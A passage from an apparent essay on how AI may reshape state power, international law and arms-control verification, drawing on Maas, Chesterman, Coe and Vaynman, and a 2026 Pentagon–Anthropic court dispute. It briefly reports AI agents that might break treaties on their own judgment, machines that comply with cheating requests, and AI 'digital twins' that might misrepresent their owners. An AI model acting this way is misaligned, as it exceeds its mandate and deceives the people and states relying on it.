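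A government might accept such a limit because it makes its promises more believable. At present a leader who wants to break a treaty needs help from officials, some of whom may refuse, leak the plan or fear prosecution. An AI agent built to serve its government but not to obey the law would provide no such check. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did. Such an agent might also break a treaty without orders if it judged that its government would benefit, and other states could not tell this from a deliberate violation. A government that meant to keep its word would therefore have trouble proving it. Agents built to refuse to violate treaties would restore some of the restraint that human officials now provide.

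Other states would still have to know that the government was using the restricted agents and had no unrestricted ones elsewhere, so the proposal depends on the methods of checking described above. It also depends on someone deciding what the treaty means. Diplomats often leave a phrase vague because precise wording would drive some parties away, but an agent has to choose an interpretation each time it acts. If each government trains its agents on its own interpretation, the agents may reproduce the disagreement automatically. *Treaty-Following AI* considers special tribunals and rules of interpretation to settle what a treaty means. Running such a tribunal would strengthen an institution if its rulings bound every party's agents. In *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, Guenther criticises the broader hope behind such schemes that AI could give every legal rule a single correct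 application and end violations.

### Maas on development, displacement and destruction

In *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas distinguishes three possible effects of AI on international law as a whole. States may *develop* the law by adapting it, for example by extending an old definition to cover a new machine. AI may *displace* the law by taking over some of its functions. Or it may *destroy* parts of the law by leaving gaps that states cannot close and giving them reasons to stop complying.

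*AI, Governance Displacement, and the (De)Fragmentation of International Law* (Maas, 2021) describes three routes to governance displacement. In the first, AI helps make rules and arbitrate disputes, and the tools that make negotiation easier would be a modest start. In the second, AI monitors and enforces rules, and the camera software has begun to do the monitoring. In the third, technical control replaces law. If a drone cannot fly across a border, no rule against crossing is needed, and its owner cannot disobey or argue that the rule does not apply. Treaty-following agents come close to this, though a written treaty would still set their limits.

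In 2019 Maas thought that AI might help to enforce compliance with international law but that a largely automated international law was unlikely. One technical obstacle has since become smaller, because language models can work from the text of a treaty, whereas programmers once had to translate legal rules into code by hand. His political argument doesn't depend on that obstacle. He expected AI to be destructive to international law in key areas, because its strategic advantages would give powerful states less reason to take part in legal regimes and obey them. For instance, a state that can watch its rivals with its own satellites and software has less need for inspectors who also watch it.

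Maas's later paper lists ten roles AI could play in the international legal order. Some are helpful, such as a "patch" or a "cure" for the splitting of international law into separate and conflicting regimes. But AI could also be an "asymmetric weapon" for those who contest the law. A government with the best legal software could search thousands of treaties and rulings for loopholes, and produce arguments faster than a small foreign ministry could answer them. If it also had the best satellites, it could document its rivals' violations in detail and publish nothing about its allies' violations.

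Maas's 2025 book surveys how AI might help monitor agreements on arms control, human rights and the environment. Chesterman, reviewing it, counts more than 400 uses of "we" and objects that the word obscures who has the power to create such arrangements and why they would want to.

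## The views that power moves to a few, and that politics decides

Chesterman's question about who "we" are applies beyond Maas's book, because states may not gain or lose together. Pessimists who ask whether states are losing power and optimists who ask whether states are gaining the means to cooperate both treat states as a single group. Some writers expect AI to shift power between governments and citizens, and between governments and companies. Others think political decisions, rather than the technology itself, determine the outcome.

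### Two ways for a state to fail

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are roughly equal in power. On one side is the "despotic Leviathan" (Thomas Hobbes's name for the state), a state strong enough to suppress society. On the other is the "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern, which is the outcome pessimists fear. The corridor is narrow because state and society each keep trying to gain power, and new technology can upset the balance. For instance, industrial work made mass protest more likely and harder to suppress, and democracies adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining.

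They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on a wide range of mental tasks. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, and they trace its effects on government through three channels.

One way AI can affect governance is by changing how rules are applied to individuals. Officials usually have some discretion in applying a rule, but simple software has none. The American tax agency automatically audits people who claim a credit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules, and the burden falls disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system could consider a person's circumstances, and could also work through the complicated returns of the rich. But it might enforce every rule all the time, and many laws are tolerable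 only because governments enforce them loosely. Tesla recalled its self-driving software in 2022 because it rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police can overlook this in people, but software leaves a record of every violation.

Power could also become concentrated through changes in how agencies are structured. In what scholars call a system-level bureaucracy, software handles the cases and few officials deal with the public. AGI could extend this arrangement to work that now needs judgment, making agencies faster, more consistent and better at sharing information. It would also let a few people at the top control an agency without persuading thousands of officials to cooperate.

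The last channel is democratic feedback. Researchers are experimenting with "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could answer consultations or vote on questions their owners have no time to study. Governments would then find out what people want much more often. But a twin might misrepresent its owner or be manipulated. Bullock and colleagues also ask whether people who delegate their vote still have a meaningful part in governing themselves.

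These channels all concern AI inside government, so they mostly risk despotism. The absent Leviathan becomes more likely if companies, citizens and criminals adopt AI faster than agencies do. Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) describes how this might happen. In New York, he wrote, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years as ride-sharing apps arrived, and the apps' ratings replaced much of the work of the city's taxi commission. He imagined private firms taking over product safety, dispute settlement and policing in the same way, until the federal government did little more than manage contracts. This is a scenario, and his own example shows that a government can regain some control. In 2018 New York capped the number of ride-sharing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers.

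The two failures would harm international institutions in different ways. An absent Leviathan can sign a treaty but can't carry it out, while a despotic one can carry it out but can also stop its citizens from telling inspectors or human rights monitors what they know. If some countries fail one way and some the other, it makes little sense to ask whether AI strengthens states in general.

### States that need their citizens less

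Bullock and colleagues worry about what a government will be able to do to its people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a different concern, that governments will stop depending on citizens for taxes, for soldiers and police, and for the officials who write and apply the law. Even a dictator now needs guards who will obey. On this account, states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies.

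AI could weaken each of these ties. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its people educated and productive. Automated police and armies would not refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and could help stop protests before they began. If AI also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need AI to understand their own rights. All of this could happen without a coup. It could become easier for the government to ignore what voters wanted even while elections continued, crime and petty corruption fell, and public services improved.

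The main evidence is a comparison with "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to citizens they hardly tax. Norway is a counterexample, because it was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Established institutions can apparently survive even when a government doesn't depend on taxpayers. But Norway still needed Norwegians to staff its police, courts and ministries, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a state that needs people for none of these. No such state has existed, so the comparison can support their argument only in part.

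They also explain why governments might reluctantly replace people in their armies and administrations with AI. A country that kept people in these roles could fall behind rivals that did not. If so, no country could safely hold back alone, and the remedy would have to include an international agreement. It would require governments to give up a means of controlling their own populations, which is harder to ask of them than giving up a weapon.

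### Companies that hold the decisions

Chesterman is more concerned with the shift of power from public to private hands. A few firms in a few countries, run by "a handful of men", decide what frontier AI (the most capable models) to build, how quickly, with what safeguards and when to release it. They also hold most of the chokepoints, stages of production with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls access to the product. The chokepoints he lists are compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI), cloud services, model development and deployment. Regulators therefore depend on these firms for much of the expertise they need to regulate them.

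International rules reach these firms only indirectly. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, United Nations member states committed to making their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but only "called on" technology companies to respect human rights.

Chesterman doesn't think states have become powerless. American export controls on advanced chips have limited other countries' ability to develop frontier models. But only a state that hosts part of the supply chain can do this. Most governments have neither the chips nor the companies, so it may matter little to them whether the US government or a Californian company makes the decision.

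### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 tested how much power the United States, the best-placed state, has over one of these firms. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's terms did not allow customers to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that AI contracts permit "any lawful use".

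Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the court's opinion to recount what followed. On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 he formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. On March 6 the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that she also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On September 25 a federal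 appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on procurement security. The majority took seriously the risk of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, whose view was that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

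The Pentagon therefore won the right to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while Anthropic won protection from a wider boycott. This may change, because on October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), writing on November 20 in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

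The dispute shows that the American government can badly hurt a leading AI company. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, many times the value of its contract. But the Pentagon had wanted to use Claude without the restrictions, and it obtained only permission to stop using it. Punishing the company was easier than making it supply the product. The majority's reasoning also supports Chesterman, since a military worries about a supplier's restrictions only when it relies on that supplier.

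Other governments can draw only limited lessons from this, because a small country would have had little business to withdraw, and without independent courts nobody would have stopped the wider ban.

These restrictions also bear on *Gradual Disempowerment*. Soldiers and intelligence officers can refuse to take part in abuses, and limits built into a model could preserve some of that check after machines replace them. But a private company set these limits, and voters did not choose it to do so. The appeals court has allowed the Pentagon to drop a supplier over such limits, so the check will not last if competitors offer the same capability without them.

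### The case for choice

The same events also fit the view that politics decides. The Pentagon bought from Anthropic in July 2025 and declared its product a risk eight months later, largely because the department had changed its policy on contract terms. Chesterman gives another example. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on certain advanced models' weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it, but kept and adapted the controls on chips. The policy changed because of an election and did not require a new technical discovery.

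Maas makes the general argument in his 2025 book, subtitled *From Technological Change to Human Choice*. He rejects the pessimistic view that AI's future is too speculative, or too inevitable, for present decisions to matter. He acknowledges a dilemma that the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. Regulators can change a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, it is hard to change. Maas is sceptical of banning AI techniques, because most have both civilian and military uses, and thinks governments should concentrate on capabilities instead. He also sees an advantage in having many overlapping institutions, because they can try different approaches and learn from one another.

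Chesterman thinks this is too hopeful, because the people with the power to build such arrangements may not want them. In his view, major changes to international institutions have required a crisis, as when the Second World War led to the United Nations, though he allows for exceptions such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. If he is right, governments still choose, but mostly after disasters.

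Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), give a different reason to think the outcome is open. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

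In a field study that Bullock and colleagues cite, a tax department used a model to find fraudulent firms, and inspections confirmed that firms the model had flagged did not exist. The department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up, a problem that a better model would not have solved.

Slow adoption would give institutions time to adapt only if it also slowed their opponents. A criminal group, unlike a government, can try a new tool without waiting for procurement reform. Breaking into a computer also has a verifiable result, because the attack either works or fails, whereas negotiating a treaty is very open-ended. Together, the two observations in *The missing quadrant* could therefore be bad for governments and still lead to the absent Leviathan, only more slowly. That is a reason to start institutional reform early, as the paper recommends.

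### When governments agree

In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Lewis (2026) writes that governments choose to cooperate only when they see the same danger, agree that it needs to be addressed, and are few in number. He argues that American and Soviet leaders met these conditions after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 because they remembered the Second World War and feared another.

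In August 2026 Lewis judged that China and Russia were unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States. China had expressed concern about AI as a weapon, but seemed to believe it could manage the risk without pausing development. He warned that even an offer to negotiate might mean little, because in talks on conventional arms China had proposed thresholds that would cover American weapons but not its own.

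Lewis prefers small groups because agreement becomes less likely as more parties are added. If each party independently has an 80% chance of accepting a text, two parties will both accept it 64% of the time, five parties 33% and twenty parties about 1%. Real negotiators do better, because they rewrite the text to win over those who object, and some governments follow others. They can also start with a small group and add members later. About two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later joined. Lewis's condition is therefore more convincing as advice on how to begin than as a limit on how many parties can eventually join.

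He would also keep company leaders from participating as equals of states, because he fears that negotiations would turn into seminars. This is hard to reconcile with Chesterman's account of who has the expertise. Governments could consult the companies without giving them a vote and then bind them through national law, though the Anthropic case suggests that binding them could involve long court fights.

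### Lerner's defence of the nation-state

Most of these writers would welcome more international cooperation. But Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, doubts that global institutions are the right response even to threats that could end civilisation. Such threats affect some countries more than others. He thinks people in the Siberian city of Yakutsk, where the average January temperature is −38°C, are unlikely to see global warming as urgent. Some countries also expect to gain a great deal from AI and nanotechnology and will not let others restrict them.

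His other arguments would apply even if every country agreed. People in a single institution tend to converge on one view, which may be wrong, while separate groups try different things. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. National governments answer to identifiable voters, which Lerner thinks makes them more decisive in an emergency. He cites the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and NASA's search for dangerous asteroids. Rivalry also helps, as when the United States went to the Moon to beat the Soviet Union. A world authority equipped with modern technology might also become a tyranny, and its subjects would have no other country to flee to.

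The calculation about teams has the same form as the one for Bostrom's "easy nukes", but in that case it supports the opposite policy. Only one of ten countries looking for a vaccine has to succeed, whereas all ten countries guarding a dangerous pathogen must. If each of those guarding a pathogen has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least one does is again 65%. Because Lerner's best examples are tasks that one country could largely complete alone, they support national competition in developing defences but offer little guidance on how to stop every country from doing something dangerous.

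Lerner recognises that a careless country puts others at risk, and wants people to weigh centralisation case by case. He also doubts that any authority could stop cheap experiments by small groups without very intrusive investigative powers. But if he is right, national governments would need those powers too.

His calculation also assumes that the teams are independent. He notes that the space shuttle Challenger had several seals for safety, but all were vulnerable to the same cold weather. Ten national teams that relied on the same AI model could likewise share its errors. The concentration of AI in a few companies may therefore weaken one of the best arguments for leaving matters to separate states.

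### Where the predictions differ

These views overlap, and a single event can support several of them. They differ more clearly in what they expect to happen next.

| View | What it predicts that the others do not | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The technologies erode states | Even rich, well-run states lose control, as small groups gain destructive power faster than governments gain defences | Capable states contain such groups for years while the tools spread |
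| They make cooperation easier | Governments sign agreements they had refused, once cheap checks that protect secrets are available | Good checks exist and rivals still refuse |
| Power moves to a few | The states and companies that control compute pull away from the rest, and governments that need fewer people answer to them less | Small states and ordinary citizens gain as much as the leaders |
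| Politics decides | Countries with the same technology get different results, and agreements follow shared fears more than technical advances | Results are much the same wherever the technology spreads, whatever governments do |

The last of these is the hardest to refute, because people can describe almost any outcome as somebody's choice. Lewis avoids this problem by naming his conditions in advance, so an effective agreement on AI among many countries that did not share a sense of danger would show that he was wrong.

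The sharpest disagreement is between Maas and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues), over how much freedom competition leaves. Both accept that people make the decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that rivals will displace anyone who holds back, so governments will end up in the same place whatever they intended. Maas's view depends on competition leaving governments enough room to accept a limit without losing by it. Governments have accepted limits on weapons before, some of which lasted for decades, and the terms they accepted give some idea of how much room they had.

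## What nuclear and other arms control shows

Arms control offers the longest record of rival governments deciding whether to limit a dangerous technology. That record also includes a well-known but mistaken forecast that such a technology would bring about the end of the state.

### Herz's forecast

In *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957), John Herz wrote that the meaning and function of the "basic protective unit", the sovereign nation-state, had become doubtful. Stirk's *John H. Herz* (2005) traces this reasoning to the philosopher Leibniz, for whom a ruler was sovereign if he could constrain his subjects and no superior power could constrain him. Herz concluded that sovereignty rested on a "hard shell" of military control around a territory. Blockades, propaganda and bombers had already weakened this shell before nuclear weapons bypassed it.

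States did not fade away, and United Nations membership grew from 82 in 1957 to 126 in 1968. That year, in *The Territorial State Revisited*, Herz (1968) took back part of his argument, which he now thought somewhat rash. One reason was that intercontinental missiles had made the superpowers' bases on their allies' land less important. In the 1950s, those bases and their garrisons had made the bloc look like the real unit of defence. Herz saw signs of a "new territoriality", but he feared it was almost too late for it to develop, and he expected the alternative to be "genuine, raw chaos" rather than world government.

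Herz was right that nuclear weapons would leave states unable to protect their people, since no state has found a way to stop a large nuclear attack. But he was wrong to expect states to lose their authority as a result. Governments relied instead on the threat of retaliation, and continued to tax, police and pay pensions. This counts against the pessimists' claim that people stop obeying a state once it cannot protect them. It is less reassuring about attacks by small groups, because they are harder to deter.

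### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control uranium and run every dangerous nuclear activity in the world. Violators would face punishment that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would give up its weapons once the controls were working.

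The order of these steps was a large part of the problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. If the scheme then collapsed, the Americans would still know how to build more. The Soviet counterproposal shifted the risk to the United States, which would have had to destroy its bombs before governments settled the controls.

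Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports how later writers explain why the plan failed. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the growing Cold War, fears for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic political manoeuvring. But they find it remarkable that a great power seriously discussed giving up a monopoly at all, and they argue that a shocking new technology can briefly make such proposals respectable.

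### Seven inspections or three

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so each side would sometimes have to let the other inspect a suspicious site. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven.

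To see how much this difference could matter, suppose that instruments detect 50 ambiguous tremors a year in one country, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Seven visits would find the test 14% of the time, and three visits 6%. If five of the tremors were secret tests, seven visits would catch at least one of them 55% of the time, and three visits 28%. Inspectors guided by good intelligence would do better. The difference between the two offers was therefore real, but neither number is a threshold at which a ban becomes verifiable. Daley describes both as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

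Opponents of a test ban could always find more uncertainty. For example, a country might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The effect is real, but Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of the negotiations, points out that its importance depended on assumptions about geology, construction and the other traces a cheat would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to the cheat, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to carry out and what would happen to a country caught attempting it.

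In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, the only kind for which verifying a ban would have required intrusive inspection, and the two superpowers went on to carry out well over a thousand of them.

Better instruments later made a full ban on nuclear tests much easier to verify. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades testing methods that went into the verification system of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. But better verification has not been enough to bring the treaty into force, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

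### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 required less of the strongest states than Baruch had proposed. The five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons could keep them, and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. According to Hatz's summary of Boudreaux and colleagues, this became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

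Nuclear safeguards start with bookkeeping. A plant reports how much nuclear material came in, went out and is left, and IAEA inspectors check the figures by measurement. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. If a plant separated 8,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1%, its records could be off by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. The agency therefore does not rely on bookkeeping alone.

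The system failed worst in Iraq, which allowed inspections of its declared material while secretly working on a bomb. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed that programme, the agency's members agreed on an additional protocol that gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but only in states that accept it.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do. Of these, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty helped limit the spread by giving governments that preferred not to have nuclear weapons a way to show their neighbours that they were not building them. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also gave those countries less reason to build a bomb.

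Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have found it harder to make new decisions. Their review conferences of 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed final document, the second because Russia objected to wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian forces had occupied. IAEA inspections continued regardless, which shows that verification can go on even when the treaty's members become less able to agree.

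### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for every member. Its inspectors watched members destroy their declared stockpiles, and the United States was the last to finish, in 2023. They also routinely inspect commercial plants that handle chemicals of concern.

The convention contains one of the strongest inspection powers in any treaty. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory, at short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The organisation's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. To protect unrelated secrets, the inspected state may cover equipment, switch off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether banned substances are present.

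No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The threat of one may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can observe violations that did not happen. Governments also have reasons to hold back. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources, a cheat may clear the site before the inspectors arrive, and a search that finds nothing will embarrass whoever asked for it. After the nerve-agent poisoning in Salisbury in 2018, Britain asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to analyse samples taken in England, but did not demand an inspection in Russia. If the power goes unused for long enough, invoking it will seem like an extraordinary accusation, which gives governments even more reason to hesitate.

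### Enough transparency, but not too much

In these cases, governments accepted inspectors in nuclear plants and chemical factories but resisted them at suspected test sites. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a general explanation. The paper starts from the puzzle that rivals spend money on an arms race when they could save it by agreeing to the same balance of power without one. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they fail to agree, because a government could let its rival inspect everything.

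Their explanation is that inspecting everywhere reveals too much. An agreement has to meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* is that monitoring must be likely enough to catch cheating that neither side finds it worth trying. The *security requirement* is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the other side would do better to break the agreement and attack, or to build weapons designed around what it has learned. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements.

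A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose a country gains 30 points if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if it is caught. With a chance *p* of being caught, its expected gain from cheating is

30(1 − p) − 20p = 30 − 50p

This falls to zero when *p* is 60%. The rival's satellites would detect cheating 20% of the time, and each inspection visit adds 10 percentage points, so reaching 60% takes four visits.

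Each visit also helps the rival plan an attack. Keeping the agreement is worth 50 points to the rival. Attacking is worth 30 points with no visits and 3 more for each visit, so it is worth 48 after six visits and 51 after seven. Four to six visits will therefore support an agreement. The table shows what happens when the circumstances change.

| Circumstances | Visits needed | Visits that are safe | Result |
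|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4 | Up to 6 | Agreement with inspections |
| The sites hold other military secrets, so each visit adds 6 points to the value of an attack | 4 | Up to 3 | No agreement |
| Satellites alone catch cheating 60% of the time | 0 | Up to 6 | Agreement without inspections |
| AI gets more out of each visit, adding 15 percentage points to detection and 8 points to the value of an attack | 3 | Up to 2 | No agreement |

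The last row illustrates Daley's warning that better monitoring can also mean better spying. AI can detect a violation from less data, but it can also infer more about other things from that data, perhaps years after the visit. In the example, this second ability makes a workable agreement impossible. Whether AI helps therefore depends on whether it improves what states can see from outside or increases what they learn from inspections.

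In the full model, the two states bargain over many periods, and Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard where spies could count it. They could not do the same for aircraft, because factories making commercial planes could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have told commercial production from bomber production, but Britain refused to let them in. Its stocks of war material had run so low, a "bareness of the cupboard" in its navy minister's words, that its security depended on keeping the shortage secret.

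Iraq in the 1990s shows the trade-off at its most severe. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to search them, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes was also responsible for his bodyguards. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and Washington took the obstruction as proof of guilt. Coe and Vaynman believe that without this trade-off Iraq would have let the inspectors in and there would have been no war in 2003. This probably claims too much, because some American officials wanted Saddam gone whatever the inspectors found.

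The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can ease the trade-off. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. In later talks it proposed permanent monitoring of a single missile plant, where a simple sensor would show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals wanted secrecy mostly to hide their own incompetence. Designers of cryptographic checks now hope to use software to do what the sensor did.

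The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That makes the cases important, but the figure doesn't show how much of the spending the trade-off caused. The cases may also be unrepresentative because Coe and Vaynman chose them, though they tried to make them varied.

They suggest that a trusted third party could ease the problem by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state is complying. This is one of the best arguments for an international inspectorate over mutual inspection, but Iraq shows how easily one government's spies can compromise such a body.

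### Telling military from civilian use

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than others. In 2023 Jane Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe proposed that two properties explain the difference. *Distinguishability* is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on a technology's physical features, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors have to look more closely when distinguishability is low. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. When integration is high, a close inspection exposes many unrelated secrets.

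Vaynman and Volpe assessed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry them, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They counted some technologies more than once because these changed over time, for a total of 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Best prospects (2 cases): long-range missiles since 1970, early satellites | Agreements with little or no inspection (16 cases): warships, aircraft, artillery |
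| **Hard to tell apart** | Agreements that need intrusive inspection (6 cases): nuclear and chemical technology | A "dead zone" (5 cases): cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

In the dead zone, governments reached only one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system. Nuclear technology is just as hard to judge from outside, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for a bomb. But it is kept in a few isolated facilities, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

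Satellites moved from the category best suited to arms control to the worst. In the 1960s a scientific satellite looked nothing like a bomb in orbit, and states agreed, without arranging inspections, to keep nuclear weapons out of space. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the United States regarded as civilian. Close inspection might have settled such disputes, but armed forces and many businesses by then depended on satellites, and American officials thought inspection would reveal too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

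This evidence is suggestive, though several of the cases have other explanations. The anti-satellite talks, for example, began as relations between the superpowers were getting worse. The superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on long-range missiles in 1964 but limited them in 1972. Vaynman and Volpe stress that missiles had by then moved into silos that looked nothing like civilian launch pads, whereas Coe and Vaynman put more weight on better satellites. Both changes happened in the same few years, so we can't tell from this case which mattered more.

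Three of the five technologies in the dead zone (modern biotechnology, cyber weapons and satellites) belong to the technology families that AI is now speeding up. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into the zone too, because an observer would need access to a system's inner workings to know its purpose, and because armies and businesses will use AI for almost everything. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of possession, although governments could then respond only after the damage was done.

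Their prediction about AI is an extrapolation, because they left out technologies that only improve or form part of other weapons, such as microprocessors, and much of military AI is of this kind. The chips that train large models may be easier to control than the models. Daley places large computing clusters somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology, since they are physical installations that use a lot of power, but the same cluster may serve a company one day and an intelligence agency the next.

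### New START and the limits of monitoring

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. As CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes, the two governments extended it in early 2021 for five years, the longest extension its terms allowed. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its part in the transparency process in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine. The treaty expired in February 2026, and nothing replaced it. By then, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the parties had abandoned the treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and observation flights.

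Satellites and the software for reading their images were improving while all this happened, so the loss of New START is hard to blame on poor monitoring. The trade-off between transparency and security played some part. When President Putin announced the suspension, he complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian nuclear sites while helping Ukraine to attack bomber bases. His complaint may have been a pretext, but it matches the fear that Coe and Vaynman describe.

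Some American sceptics think the emphasis on monitoring is misplaced. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that hostile states will not limit weapons they consider critical to their political goals, and that Washington tends to overlook violations to preserve an agreement. The historian John Maurer is less gloomy in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018). He finds that governments negotiate for disarmament, stability or advantage, and that the Nixon administration pursued several of these aims at once in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should want it as cheaply as possible, so the search for advantage cannot by itself explain why agreements are so rare. Their reply is more convincing for a state that could keep its lead under an agreement than for one that expects to win the arms race.

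It is also unclear what would lead governments to resume arms control negotiations. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more open to arms control, so a near miss might not be enough. A nuclear crisis in South Asia might do more, but he points out that monitoring is harder to combine with security when the forces are small. A country with a few dozen warheads has more to lose than one with thousands if inspectors learn where they are. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues, according to New Books Network, that uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control possible.

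### Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

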